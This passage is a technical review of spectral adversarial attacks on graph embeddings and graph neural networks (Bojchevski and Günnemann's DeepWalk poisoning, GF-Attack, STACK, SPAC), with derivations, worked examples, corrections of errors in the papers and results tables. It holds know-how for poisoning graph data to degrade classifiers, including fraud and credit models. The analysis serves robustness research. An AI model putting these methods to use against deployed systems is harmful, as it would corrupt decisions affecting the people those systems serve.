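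Their preferred method has a closed form. It starts from the generalised eigenvalue problem A u = λ D u, where each λ is 1 minus an eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. Scale the eigenvectors so that u^T D u = 1, and write S for (P + ... + P^T) D^(-1), the part of M without the constants. Then

S = U (Λ + Λ² + ... + Λ^T) U^T

(the superscript on U means transpose, and the last one on Λ is the window size). An edge flip simply adds something to A and to D, so the first-order formula from the previous section applies directly:

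Δλ ≈ w [2 u_i u_j - λ (u_i² + u_j²)]

Had they used D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), the flip would have rescaled whole rows and columns, which is harder to handle.

The columns of U are perpendicular only after weighting by D, so the sums of powers of λ are not themselves the singular values of S. They do provide a bound. Qiu and colleagues had shown that, once both lists are sorted, each singular value of S is at most

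(1 / d_min) |λ + λ² + ... + λ^T|

where d_min is the smallest degree in the graph. The attack inserts the estimated eigenvalues, sorts the results, drops the K largest, and takes the square root of the sum of the squares of the rest. Multiplying by (vol + 2w) / (T b) gives the score of the flip.

This score leaves out the logarithm and the cut-off at 1. Bojchevski and Günnemann explain that no tools exist for deriving the spectrum of M̂ from that of M. The score is also built from an upper bound, and pushing up an upper bound need not push up the loss underneath it. Whether it works is therefore an empirical matter, which the small graph can illustrate. By symmetry, its 15 possible flips fall into five types:

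| Flip | True loss | Closed-form score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837 | 1.561 |
| Add 1-4 | 0.841 | 1.866 |
| Add 1-6 | 0.802 | 1.389 |
| Remove 3-4 | 0.811 | 1.480 |
| Remove 1-2 | 0.572 | 2.561 |
| Remove 1-3 | 0.571 | 2.518 |

The last two rows are badly wrong because removing either edge lowers the smallest degree, d_min, from 2 to 1, which doubles the bound without doubling any singular value. With d_min held at 2, the two scores are 1.281 and 1.259, and all six rows are in the right order. Large sparse graphs usually have many nodes of degree 1, so d_min stays at 1 and this problem does not arise.

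Another weakness in the row for 1-6 is that the eigenvalue -0.5 occurs twice, and the score of 1.389 depends on treating the pair together. A bad choice of individual eigenvectors gives 1.617, which would wrongly rank the flip above leaving the graph unchanged.

Every entry of M between the two triangles stays at or below 1 whichever of the 15 flips the attacker makes, so the triangles stay on separate axes. A higher loss therefore does not necessarily mean that a classifier will make more mistakes.

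### How good the score is on Cora

Bojchevski and Günnemann drew 20,000 random candidate flips on Cora and compared their scores with the true loss, including the logarithm. With K = 32, the correlation was 0.90 for the closed form and 0.11 for the gradient version. They report the same advantage for K = 64 and K = 128. This is good evidence that the closed form tracks the loss over typical flips. But the attack uses only the few hundred highest-scoring candidates, and a correlation over random ones could hide large errors among them.

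They also computed the exact eigenvalues after 5,000 random flips. The estimation errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues. This result is weaker than it sounds, because one flip changes only two rows and two columns of D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), so the 2,810 eigenvalues can move by at most 8 in total, or about 0.003 each on average. An estimate of "no change" would also look accurate on this test. Comparing the errors with the true changes in the eigenvalues would have been a better test.

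### Choosing the flips

For removals, every edge is a candidate except one random edge per node, which the attack sets aside so that no node becomes isolated. Additions involve too many pairs to score them all, so the attack samples 20,000, about 0.5% of the possible additions on Cora. It scores every candidate against the clean graph and takes the f highest.

Finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to |V|·|E|, the number of nodes times the number of edges. Scoring C candidates adds C·|V| log |V|, mostly for sorting. On these graphs, estimating the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds, and the work splits easily across processors.

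Bojchevski and Günnemann also tried a variant for additions called add-by-remove, which adds random edges, several times as many as f, then uses the removal scores to take out all but f of them. This worked better than scoring additions directly. They don't explain why, but one difference is that add-by-remove scores each new edge in a graph that already contains the other new edges.

### Damage to the embeddings

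All the main experiments use T = 5, b = 5 and K = 64. After the attack, DeepWalk learns new embeddings from the poisoned graph, and a logistic regression classifier predicts each node's class from them. Classification is only a proxy, since the general attack never uses the labels.

The comparison attacks flip random edges, edges between high-degree nodes, or edges that are central in the line graph (a graph in which each original edge becomes a node). On Cora, the closed-form attack and its add-by-remove variant caused up to about 5% more damage than the strongest of these. On PolBlogs, adding 6% of edges, or about 1,000, cut classification performance by more than 23%. Removing edges from PolBlogs did less damage.

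The PolBlogs figure deserves some caution because *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, reported a drop of 10% for adding the same share of edges. In that version, when adding edges, the gradient attack raised DeepWalk's loss more than the closed form did, but the closed form harmed classification more. Of the simple attacks in the later version, the degree heuristic raised the loss most but did not harm classification most. The loss that the attack maximises is therefore a usable but imprecise guide to downstream damage.

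Real attackers control only some of the nodes, so Bojchevski and Günnemann put 10%, 25% or 50% of the nodes off limits and discarded every candidate pair that included one. With half the nodes off limits, only about a quarter of all pairs remain. The attack weakened as more nodes were put off limits but still did more damage than the simple attacks.

The 1,000 edges that the attack rated highest for removal on Cora connected nodes of low, medium and high degree, and their centrality was distributed much like that of other edges. The authors conclude that no simple rule could replace the spectral score, although they checked only degree and edge centrality. Researchers still commonly use such heuristics to test embeddings. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022) compared nine methods under random and heuristic edge attacks, and described the robustness of unsupervised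 embeddings as poorly understood.

### Targeting one node or a set of links

Making the embeddings worse on average is of little use for getting one particular node misclassified. A targeted attack must predict the target's embedding, which depends on the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. To keep the calculation manageable, Bojchevski and Günnemann replace the DeepWalk embedding with a surrogate, U (Λ + ... + Λ^T), whose rows they can estimate after any edge flip. They found no significant loss of performance when they used the surrogate instead of the factorised embedding.

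As with the eigenvalues, perturbing A u = λ D u and dropping products of small changes leaves

(A - λD) Δu = -(ΔA - λ ΔD - Δλ D) u

The matrix A - λD has no inverse, because it sends u to zero. But the right-hand side is perpendicular to u, which is exactly what the formula for Δλ guarantees, so a solution exists. The pseudo-inverse, written with a superscript +, picks the shortest one:

Δu = -(A - λD)^+ (ΔA - λ ΔD - Δλ D) u

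This is the paper's Lemma 4. For a single flip, write e_i for the vector with a 1 at node i and zeros elsewhere. Then

u' ≈ u - (A - λD)^+ { w [(u_j - λ u_i) e_i + (u_i - λ u_j) e_j] - Δλ D u }

Theorem 3 in the preprint should match this formula, but it multiplies the whole expression in braces by w. Since Δλ already contains w, the last term has the wrong sign when the flip removes an edge. The general formula on Bojchevski and Günnemann's conference poster is correct. The error has no effect if all nodes have the same degree, because D u is then a multiple of u and the pseudo-inverse removes it. Its effect is modest on the six-node graph, where removing edge 3-4 should make the second eigenvector's entries at nodes 3 and 1 equal. The correct formula raises the ratio of the two entries from 0.59 to 0.86, and the printed formula happens to get closer to 1, at 0.90.

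The pseudo-inverse does not depend on the flip, so the attacker computes it once for each eigenvector and reuses it. This took minutes on the paper's graphs. Repeated eigenvalues no longer cause a division by zero, but only because the pseudo-inverse leaves out any mixing among eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues that are close but unequal still cause problems.

**Node classification.** The candidate flips are all node pairs that include the target, because flips elsewhere did much less damage in early tests. The attacker trains ten classifiers on the clean surrogate embedding and estimates the target's new vector after each candidate flip. Each flip's score is the classifiers' average margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus that of the most likely wrong class. The attacker chooses the flips with the smallest margins. Unlike the general attack, this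 one needs labels. It also assumes that the victim's classifier, which is trained after the attack, will resemble one trained on clean data.

When each node of Cora was targeted in turn, the attack left 77.89% misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Both rates count every node with a negative margin, including any the classifier already misclassified on the clean graph. High-degree nodes were harder to attack. The targeted attack sometimes succeeded on the highest-degree nodes, but the simple attacks never did.

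The budget, the target's degree plus three, was chosen to keep degrees from changing noticeably, but it is generous. An attacker could remove all but one of the target's edges and still have four flips left to add false ones.

In an attack on link prediction, the attacker picks a set of node pairs and tries to make linked pairs look unrelated and unlinked pairs look similar, without flipping any pair in the set. Bojchevski and Günnemann targeted 10% of the edges and three times as many unlinked pairs. For each candidate flip, they estimated the new vectors, ranked the target pairs by the dot products of their vectors, and computed the average precision of that ranking. The attack keeps the flips that lower this precision most.

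On Cora, flipping about 12.5% of the edges reduced performance by almost 10%, far more than the simple attacks did. That is roughly 1,000 flips, more than the 800 or so linked pairs under attack. Removing edges was more effective than adding them.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker may not know which model the victim uses. To test whether this matters, Bojchevski and Günnemann used the general attack to remove the highest-scoring edges, then trained six models on the resulting graph. The table gives the change in F1, a measure of classification accuracy, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for the spectral attack, and the second is for their strongest simple attack, which removes the edges most central in the line graph.

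| Victim | Cora, 250 removed | Cora, 500 removed | CiteSeer, 250 removed | CiteSeer, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, factorised | -3.59 / -0.61 | -5.22 / -0.71 | -7.59 / -0.40 | -9.68 / -2.15 |
| DeepWalk, skip-gram | -3.97 / -0.65 | -4.71 / -1.22 | -5.73 / -1.16 | -11.47 / -2.33 |
| node2vec | -2.04 / -0.57 | -3.48 / -0.64 | -6.45 / -0.26 | -10.24 / -1.01 |
| Spectral embedding | -2.11 / -0.86 | -4.57 / -0.51 | -3.58 / +0.11 | -4.57 / +0.38 |
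| Label propagation | -5.78 / -1.23 | -8.95 / -2.69 | -4.99 / -1.08 | -6.27 / -3.15 |
| GCN | -3.34 / -6.33 | -2.33 / -0.64 | -2.21 / -0.70 | -8.61 / -1.40 |

The budgets are 3.1% and 6.3% of the edges on Cora, and 6.8% and 13.6% on CiteSeer.

The second row shows that the attack hurts DeepWalk trained on sampled walks about as much as the factorised version, which answers the earlier worry about equivalence. The attack also transfers to spectral embedding and to node2vec, which uses biased random walks. Label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges and learns no embedding, had the largest drops on Cora.

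The GCN results are less convincing. With 250 removals on Cora, the simple attack did nearly twice as much damage as the spectral one. The spectral attack also did less damage with 500 removals than with 250. The table has no error bars, but the result for skip-gram DeepWalk with 250 removals on Cora changed from -2.37 in the earlier version of the paper to -3.97 in the later one, so a difference of a point or two between cells may mean little. Most of the gaps in the DeepWalk and node2vec rows are larger.

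DeepRobust, a software library for testing graph models, now includes the attack, along with implementations of DeepWalk and node2vec to test it on. Its documentation covers these in *Node Embedding Attack and Defense*.

### The attack on Laplacian spectral embedding

The paper's appendix adapts the method to spectral embedding. A spectral embedding Z minimises the trace of Z^T L Z over matrices with K orthonormal columns, and the minimum is the sum of the K smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian L. The appendix uses this sum as the loss, which the attacker tries to raise. Unlike DeepWalk's loss, which came from the part of the spectrum that the embedding discards, this loss comes from the part it keeps.

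The normalised version (Theorem 4) uses the first-order estimate from the previous section. For the unnormalised L, Theorem 5 in the preprint reads

λ' ≈ λ - w (u_i - u_j)²

The minus sign in the printed formula is a mistake. The proof below it derives λ + u^T ΔL u with ΔL = w b b^T, so the sign should be plus. A minus sign would also mean that adding an edge lowers eigenvalues, which is impossible. For adding edge 1-6 to the six-node graph, the printed formula gives 0.438 - 0.864 = -0.426, but a Laplacian has no negative eigenvalues. An attacker who used the printed formula would favour removing edge 3-4, the worst choice for raising the sum of the two smallest eigenvalues.

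With the sign corrected, removing an edge can never raise the loss on L, so the attacker would only add edges. But on the normalised Laplacian a removal can raise the loss, as removing edge 1-2 does in the six-node graph.

The appendix reports no experiments with this attack. The spectral embedding row in the transfer table comes from edges that the attack selected for DeepWalk. The objective itself is also questionable, because a larger eigenvalue does not imply a worse eigenvector. Adding both 1-6 and 2-5 produces a triangular prism, whose second eigenvector is 0.408 at every node of one triangle and -0.408 at every node of the other. The loss rises from 0.438 to 2, yet the two clusters are easier to tell apart than before.

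### What one-at-a-time scoring misses

All of these attacks score each flip alone on the clean graph and then make the best f together. Two flips with the same score can have quite different effects once they are combined. Each of the four possible edges from nodes 1 and 2 to nodes 5 and 6 raises the second eigenvalue of L by 0.562 on its own. Suppose the attacker can add two of them:

| Edges added | Second eigenvalue of L | Second eigenvector at nodes 1, 2, 3 |
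|---|---|---|
| 1-6 and 2-5 | 2 | 0.408, 0.408, 0.408 |
| 1-6 and 1-5 | 1.438 | 0.086, 0.702, 0.308 |

The separate true gains add up to 1.562 for both pairs, which is too low for the first pair and too high for the second. Better estimates for single flips would not help, because the error comes from the interaction between the flips.

Recomputing the eigenvectors after the first flip, 1-6, breaks the tie, and the first-order formula then gives 2-5 a gain of 1.333 and 1-5 a gain of 0.75. In Bojchevski and Günnemann's experiments on DeepWalk, however, periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues brought no benefit. This may be because flips in a large sparse graph are far enough apart to interact only weakly, or because the errors from the dropped logarithm and the singular-value bound matter more. Later attacks on graph filters score several flips jointly.

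Recomputing would not fix the objective either, because the attacker would choose the first pair, which leaves the clusters intact. The second pair raises the eigenvalue less but moves node 1 almost to zero, the boundary between the clusters.

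## Attacking graph filters without labels or predictions

Bojchevski and Günnemann designed their score for DeepWalk and then found that it also harmed other models. Chang and colleagues set out to attack a range of models from the start. Their GF-Attack (short for graph filter attack) targets any model that consists of a graph filter followed by learned weights. It works in the restricted black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to labels, predictions or parameters.

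### Four models in one form

The common form has two steps:

X̃ = h(S) X, then Z = σ(X̃ Θ)

Here X holds the node features, Θ the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. S is a matrix that links only neighbouring nodes, and h is a polynomial. The attacker can compute h(S) from the edges alone. Writing Â for D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), the four victims become:

| Victim | Filter h(S) | Input X | What follows |
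|---|---|---|---|
| GCN and SGC, K layers | (Â + I)^K | node features | learned weights |
| LINE | D^(-1) A | identity matrix, divided by b | fixed weights, then a logarithm |
| DeepWalk, window K | average of the first K powers of D^(-1) A | identity matrix, divided by b | fixed weights, then a logarithm |

SGC (simple graph convolution) is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers, so its K layers collapse into one filter and one weight matrix. LINE is DeepWalk with a window of 1. The rows for DeepWalk and LINE both use the matrix factorisation of Qiu and colleagues.

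The filter description fits the GCN least well, because a GCN with two or more layers applies a nonlinear function between them, so no single polynomial filter describes it. Chang and colleagues reply that the designers of SGC found that SGC and the GCN filter in similar ways, and that the attack works on two-layer GCNs in practice.

A second mismatch, which they do not discuss, is that Â + I is the filter Kipf and Welling had before they added self-edges and normalised again. On the six-node graph, (Â + I)/2 has the eigenvalues 1, 0.898, 0.417, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.186, whereas the GCN's actual filter has 1, 0.860, 0.167, 0, 0 and -0.194. The largest eigenvalues of the two filters are close, but the smallest, which GF-Attack uses, differ.

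### The low-rank objective

Without labels, the attacker needs some other measure of a good embedding. Chang and colleagues start from the observation that embeddings tend to have low rank, meaning that a few directions hold most of their content. They therefore measure how much is lost when the filter keeps only its T largest eigenvalues:

Loss = ‖h(S') X - h(S')_T X‖²

where S' comes from the changed graph, and the norm is the Frobenius norm. A higher loss is supposed to mean a worse embedding. They then replace this loss with an upper bound:

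Loss ≤ (sum of λ_i'² over i > T) × (sum of ‖u_i^T X‖² over i > T)

The first factor combines the filter's discarded eigenvalues, and the second measures how much of the node features lies along the discarded eigenvectors. For a K-layer GCN or SGC, each λ_i'² is (1 + μ_i)^(2K), where μ_i is an eigenvalue of the changed Â.

Because the eigenvectors are orthogonal, the loss is exactly the sum of λ_i'² ‖u_i^T X‖² over i > T. Chang and colleagues use the bound because they consider the loss itself hard to optimise, but this sum needs only the same quantities as the bound and keeps each eigenvalue paired with its own projection.

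The choice of T also seems inconsistent with the motivation. In the experiments n - T is 128, so the "low-rank" approximation keeps 95% of the eigenvalues on a graph of about 2,500 nodes. The attack's objective is then to enlarge the 128 components that the filter already suppresses most.

### Choosing an edge

GF-Attack scores candidates using the first-order estimate for the generalised problem A u = λ D u. Chang and colleagues state this estimate as their Theorem 3, and their proof only cites Zhu and colleagues' 2018 paper on DHPE. The credit is fair, although the reader has to substitute A and D for the matrices in that paper.

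The theorem also treats the eigenvectors of Â as solutions of the generalised problem, but the two differ by a factor of D^(1/2) unless all degrees are equal. The error is small on the six-node graph, where it changes the estimate of the second normalised Laplacian eigenvalue after adding edge 1-6 from 0.560 to 0.527.

For a target node t, the attack considers flipping every node pair that includes t. It estimates how each flip would change the eigenvalues of the clean graph, computes the score, and makes the flips with the highest scores. Only the choice of candidates depends on t. The score describes the whole graph and does not use the class of t.

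The algorithm updates the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. As long as every candidate discards the same eigenvectors, the second factor of the bound is constant, and the node features have no effect on which edge is chosen. The ranking in this procedure comes from the eigenvalues, although Chang and colleagues present the use of features as an advantage over Bojchevski and Günnemann.

### One edge per target

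In the experiments, the attacker may flip a single edge for each target. The datasets are Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, a larger citation network of medical papers. Each cell lists the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first under GF-Attack and then under the strongest competitor.

| Victim | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 7.06 / 5.20 | 7.78 / 6.50 | 7.96 / 6.40 |
| SGC | 6.73 / 5.62 | 6.19 / 5.21 | 7.20 / 6.11 |
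| DeepWalk | 5.31 / 6.29 | 12.50 / 12.56 | 7.43 / 6.10 |
| LINE | 13.27 / 12.40 | 22.11 / 20.10 | 14.16 / 13.21 |

GF-Attack comes first in ten of the twelve cells. Bojchevski and Günnemann's targeted attack wins the other two, both on the model it was designed for. In most of the ten cells GF-Attack wins, its competitor is RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning to choose which edges to flip. On CiteSeer, GF-Attack took 13 seconds per target, compared with 147 for Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack and 223 for RL-S2V.

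Random flips lower the GCN's accuracy on Cora by 1.90 points. As described, this baseline flips an edge anywhere in the graph, while GF-Attack always flips one at the target node. If the experiment followed that description, some of the gap between the two attacks comes from the location of the flipped edge rather than from GF-Attack's score.

The Cora results differ between versions. In the preprint, Chang and colleagues reported drops of 7.60 for the GCN and 9.73 for SGC, and the other ten figures are the same.

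Chang and colleagues tested GCNs and SGCs with two to five layers on CiteSeer. They concluded that the attack always did better against SGC, and conjectured that the nonlinear steps make a GCN more robust. Yet in the published table, the GCN loses more accuracy than SGC on all three datasets. SGC has the lower accuracy on CiteSeer after the attack, but it was already almost three points lower before the attack.

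### The extended version

A longer version, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021), removes two assumptions about what the attacker knows. The first is that the attacker knows the number of layers. If all the discarded eigenvalues of Â are negative, 1 + μ_i lies between 0 and 1, so (1 + μ_i)^(2K) shrinks as K grows. The objective for a large K is therefore a lower bound on the objective for every shallower model, and the attacker can pick a large K without knowing the victim's depth. A similar theorem covers DeepWalk's window, provided that K exceeds a threshold. The attacker is now maximising a lower bound on an upper bound on the loss. In tests on CiteSeer, K = 5 did best in most cases.

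The second assumption is the type of model. The main experiments now use the GCN objective against every victim, including DeepWalk, LINE and ChebyNet, a network that learns its filter as well as its weights. GF-Attack had the largest effect in 14 of 15 combinations of victim and dataset under poisoning. It also won all six comparisons under evasion:

| Victim | Cora, poisoning | Cora, evasion | CiteSeer, poisoning | CiteSeer, evasion |
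|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.56 | 4.76 | 8.47 | 4.14 |
| SGC | 7.09 | 5.23 | 9.04 | 5.33 |
| ChebyNet | 9.10 | 4.54 | 8.06 | 4.96 |

The theory assumes fixed weights, which is the evasion setting, but the attack does more damage when the victim trains on the changed graph. Here SGC loses more than the GCN in every column, the reverse of the published 2020 table. It is unclear from this evidence whether nonlinearity helps protect a GCN, but it clearly does not stop the attack.

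### Does raising the bound raise the loss?

GF-Attack has the same weakness as Bojchevski and Günnemann's score, in that raising the bound does not necessarily raise the loss. The extended version responds with a theorem that the loss and the bound are "monotonically related" if all the discarded filter eigenvalues have the same sign. The argument is that neither can fall when a discarded eigenvalue grows in magnitude, so the two must rank any pair of changes the same way.

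That conclusion does not follow, because a flip moves many eigenvalues at once. Some rise and others fall, since the eigenvalues of Â always sum to zero. Suppose two discarded eigenvalues are both 0.4, and the features put a weight of 0.9 on the first eigenvector and 0.1 on the second. Raising the first eigenvalue to 0.5 gives a loss of 0.241 and a bound of 0.41. Raising the second to 0.6 instead gives a loss of only 0.180 but a bound of 0.52, so maximizing the bound selects the change with the smaller loss.

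It also happens with an actual edge. In this example, the six-node graph has a single feature, equal to 1 on the first triangle and 0 on the second, with K = 2 and T = 2. The table uses exact eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

| | Before | After adding 1-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared discarded eigenvalues | 0.626 | 1.242 |
| Upper bound | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Loss | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |

The bound more than doubles while the loss roughly halves, even though the filter meets the theorem's requirement that all its eigenvalues be positive. After the flip, the largest discarded eigenvalue belongs to a vector whose entries at nodes 1 and 6 have the opposite sign to those at nodes 3 and 4. The feature is constant on each triangle, so it has no component along that vector, and the size of the eigenvalue does not affect the loss.

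Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker should maximise the loss because training implicitly minimises it. But h(S) X contains no trained weights, so training cannot change it. The evidence for the objective is therefore the accuracy tables. Neither version reports how closely the score follows the exact loss, which Bojchevski and Günnemann did check for theirs.

### Maximising the change in the filter

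GF-Attack as first published requires rough knowledge of the type of model being attacked. *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposes STACK, short for strict black-box attack, for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim model and cannot query it. The paper's example of a victim is a bank's internal credit model, which customers never see.

STACK uses a family of filters,

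S = D^(-α) A D^(-1+α)

with a self-edge at every node included in A and D. Setting α to 1/2 gives the GCN's filter, and setting it to 1 gives the step probabilities of a random walk. The attack looks for the flips that change the filter most:

L1 = ‖(S')^k - S^k‖

This depends on α, which the attacker does not know. The eigenvalues of S do not, since for every α they solve A u = λ D u. Xu and colleagues therefore switch to

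L2 = | √(sum of λ_i'^(2k)) - √(sum of λ_i^(2k)) |

and state that L2 never exceeds L1. The proof that Xu and colleagues gave in a 2020 preprint is one application of the triangle inequality, and it covers only α = 1/2, where S is symmetric.

A lower bound is more useful to an attacker than an upper bound, because a high L2 guarantees a high L1, though L1 can also be high when L2 is low. The table gives L1 and L2 for the six-node graph, with k = 1 and α = 1/2.

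| Change | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 1-2 | 0.543 | 0.080 |
| Remove 1-3 | 0.469 | 0.083 |
| Remove 3-4 | 0.394 | 0.071 |
| Add 1-6 | 0.391 | 0.064 |
| Add 1-4 | 0.349 | 0.061 |
| Remove 3-4 and add 1-6 | 0.542 | 0 |

L2 ranks single flips in nearly the same order as L1. On Cora, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, Xu and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 between L1 and their estimate of L2. The last row is an exception because moving the bridge between the triangles produces the same graph with its nodes renumbered. The spectrum is identical, so L2 does not register the change.

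Neither quantity distinguishes harmful changes from helpful ones. Removing edge 3-4 changes the filter about as much as adding edge 1-6, but it completely separates the two clusters and would make classification easier.

### Scoring flips in sequence

Unlike GF-Attack, STACK partly accounts for how flips interact. It draws 20,000 random candidates, makes the best flip, updates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and scores the remaining candidates again. It does not search over sets of flips.

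The standard eigenvector formula is too slow for this and fails when eigenvalues are equal. Xu and colleagues instead multiply the old eigenvector once by the new step-probability matrix and divide by the absolute value of the old eigenvalue. This changes only the entries at the two ends of the flipped edge, and the formula contains no eigengap. When edge 1-6 is added to the six-node graph, the correct ratio of the second eigenvector's entries at nodes 1, 2 and 3 is 0.55 : 1 : 0.55, and the update gives 0.46 : 1 : 0.58.

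Such errors build up, so STACK has a restart rule. Correct eigenvectors satisfy U^T D U = I. After each flip, the attack averages the absolute off-diagonal entries of U^T D U and recomputes the exact eigenvectors if the average exceeds 0.03. In tests on random graphs with 1,000 nodes and ten flips, the version without restarts tended to overestimate the eigenvalue changes.

For the setting used in all the main experiments, k = 1, none of this machinery is necessary. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is then

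sum over nodes of 1/d_i² + sum over edges of 2/(d_i d_j)

where each degree includes the self-edge. On the six-node graph both ways of computing it give 1.806. A flip changes only the terms near its two ends, so an attacker could score every flip exactly, and update the scores after each one, without computing an eigenvalue. In this setting STACK's objective is a statistic of the degrees.

The formula's terms are largest where degrees are small, which also explains why the edges STACK selects on PolBlogs tend to have low centrality, as Xu and colleagues observed. On Cora, picking the pairs with the lowest total degree lowered a GCN's score by 2.27%, compared with 1.12% for the pairs with the highest total degree and 5.27% for STACK.

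### How much damage STACK does

In the main test, the attacker can flip 10% of the edges. A fourth dataset, Telecom, is a network of phone calls among 34,210 people, some of whom have been reported as fraudsters. The table shows the drop in a GCN's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes), in percent.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.97 | 2.02 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
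| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| GF-Attack | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| Gradient ascent on L1 | 4.22 | 2.14 | 2.35 | 2.89 |
| STACK | 5.27 | 3.98 | 5.32 | 4.24 |
| White-box attack | 11.36 | 6.42 | 3.88 | 5.57 |

STACK also reduced the performance of node2vec and label propagation the most on all four datasets, though its margins over random flips were smaller for these two methods. On CiteSeer, node2vec's performance fell 9.32% under STACK and 7.47% under random flips. The abstract gives the overall drop as 5.5%, but the twelve results for STACK average 6.2%.

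GF-Attack beat random flips in only three of the twelve tests. Xu and colleagues had converted it from a targeted attack to a general one by ranking flips across the whole graph. Its designers never proposed this use, so the tests don't refute the one-edge results, but they do suggest that the score has little value when flips don't have to touch a chosen target.

Comparisons with two simpler versions of STACK show how much sequential scoring contributes. Updating after each flip added an average of 0.7 points of damage over the twelve tests, and restarts added another 0.8. Bojchevski and Günnemann had found no benefit from recomputing eigenvectors, but their attack uses a different objective, and STACK's budget of about 800 flips on Cora gives flips more opportunity to interact.

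An attacker who does have labels can add L2 to the objective of Nettack, an attack that uses a substitute model to get one chosen node misclassified. This raised the misclassification rate from 53% to 57% on Cora and from 60% to 63% on CiteSeer. With 30 targets per dataset, each gain is about one node.

Xu and colleagues also attacked classifiers of whole graphs, such as proteins, with a budget of 20% of the edges. They report an average drop of 29.5%, compared with 26.0% for random flips with the same budget.

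## Maximising the change in Laplacian eigenvalues

STACK compares the overall size of a filter's spectrum before and after an attack, so a rise in one eigenvalue can cancel a fall in another. SPAC (spectral attack), which Lin and colleagues published the same year, compares the two spectra one eigenvalue at a time. Like GF-Attack and STACK, it needs no labels, predictions or trained weights.

### From the GCN filter to spectral distance

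A graph filter computes U g(Λ) U^T x, where g(Λ) holds the multiplier for each eigenvector. Lin and colleagues measure the disruption of a filter by the change in its multipliers:

‖g(Λ) - g(Λ')‖

Here Λ and Λ' hold the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian before and after the attack, both in increasing order. This quantity still depends on g, which varies between models, so they insert the filter that Kipf and Welling derived for the GCN. With the learned scale factor left out, that filter multiplies each eigenvector by 2 - λ. The 2 cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the spectral distance:

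distance = √( sum over k of (λ_k' - λ_k)² )

Lin and colleagues write the multiplier as 1 - λ because they skip a rescaling step, but the distance is the same. More importantly, SPAC, like GF-Attack, targets the filter without the added self-edges. With those edges, the multipliers are no longer a simple function of λ.

A standard result, the Hoffman-Wielandt inequality, supports this choice of objective. It guarantees that the spectral distance never exceeds the Frobenius norm of L_sym' - L_sym, so a large distance always means a large change in the filter matrix. If the attacker uses the GCN's own filter, which includes self-edges, the spectral distance is also at least L2, the quantity STACK maximises, and at most L1, STACK's measure of the full change in the filter. For removing edge 1-2 from the six-node graph, L2 is 0.080, the spectral distance is 0.354 and L1 is 0.543. Comparing eigenvalues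 individually thus gives a much tighter lower bound on the damage to the filter than L2 does, but the attacker has to compute them.

### Searching for the best flips

The attacker wants the set of flips within the budget that gives the largest spectral distance. Trying every set is infeasible. SPAC uses a method that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) developed in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* for attacks on classification loss, rather than scoring flips one at a time as the earlier attacks do.

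The first step is to relax the problem. Instead of a yes-or-no decision, each pair of nodes gets a number Δ_ij between 0 and 1, and the changed adjacency matrix is

A'_ij = A_ij + C_ij Δ_ij

where C_ij is 1 if the pair has no edge and -1 if it has one. A value of 0.3 creates a new edge of weight 0.3 or weakens an existing edge to 0.7. The Δ values may not add up to more than the budget. Because they vary continuously, the attacker can follow the gradient of the distance.

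Lin and colleagues obtain this gradient with the chain rule, going from the distance to the eigenvalues, from the eigenvalues to the entries of the Laplacian, and from those to Δ. The result simplifies to

C_ij × sum over k of [(λ_k' - λ_k) / distance] × [(u_ki - u_kj)² - λ_k' (u_ki² + u_kj²)]

where u_k solves L u = λ D u on the current, partly changed graph, scaled so that u^T D u = 1. The second bracket is the first-order formula for an edge flip, which Bojchevski and Günnemann used to score candidates. SPAC adds up these formulas over all eigenvalues and weights each one by how far its eigenvalue has already moved. An eigenvalue that has risen gets pushed up further, and one that has fallen gets pushed down.

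On the unchanged graph, every λ_k' equals λ_k and the distance is zero, so the weights are 0/0. The search therefore has to start from another point, and its first direction depends on that point. Lin and colleagues specify only that the initial values lie between 0 and 1.

Repeated eigenvalues cause a second difficulty because their derivatives may not exist. In the six-node graph, the normalised eigenvalue 1.5 occurs twice because swapping nodes 1 and 2 leaves the graph unchanged, as does swapping 5 and 6. SPAC breaks such symmetries by adding a tiny random number to every entry of A', with the same number for (i, j) and (j, i). This almost always separates the eigenvalues and makes the gradient computable, but the individual eigenvectors still aren't meaningful because the noise determines which ones the solver returns.

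After each gradient step, some values may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, or their total may exceed the budget. Xu, Chen and colleagues correct both by projecting the values onto the nearest permitted point. They first clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still too high, they instead subtract the same number μ from all the original values before clipping, and use bisection to find the μ that makes the total equal the budget. Suppose the budget is 2 and a step produces the values 1.3, 0.8, 0.5 and -0.1. Clipping gives 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which total 2.3. Subtracting μ = 0.15 before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which total 2.

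SPAC repeats this for 100 steps. The step size is 100 times the budget share, divided by the square root of the step number, so with a 5% budget it shrinks from 5 to 0.5.

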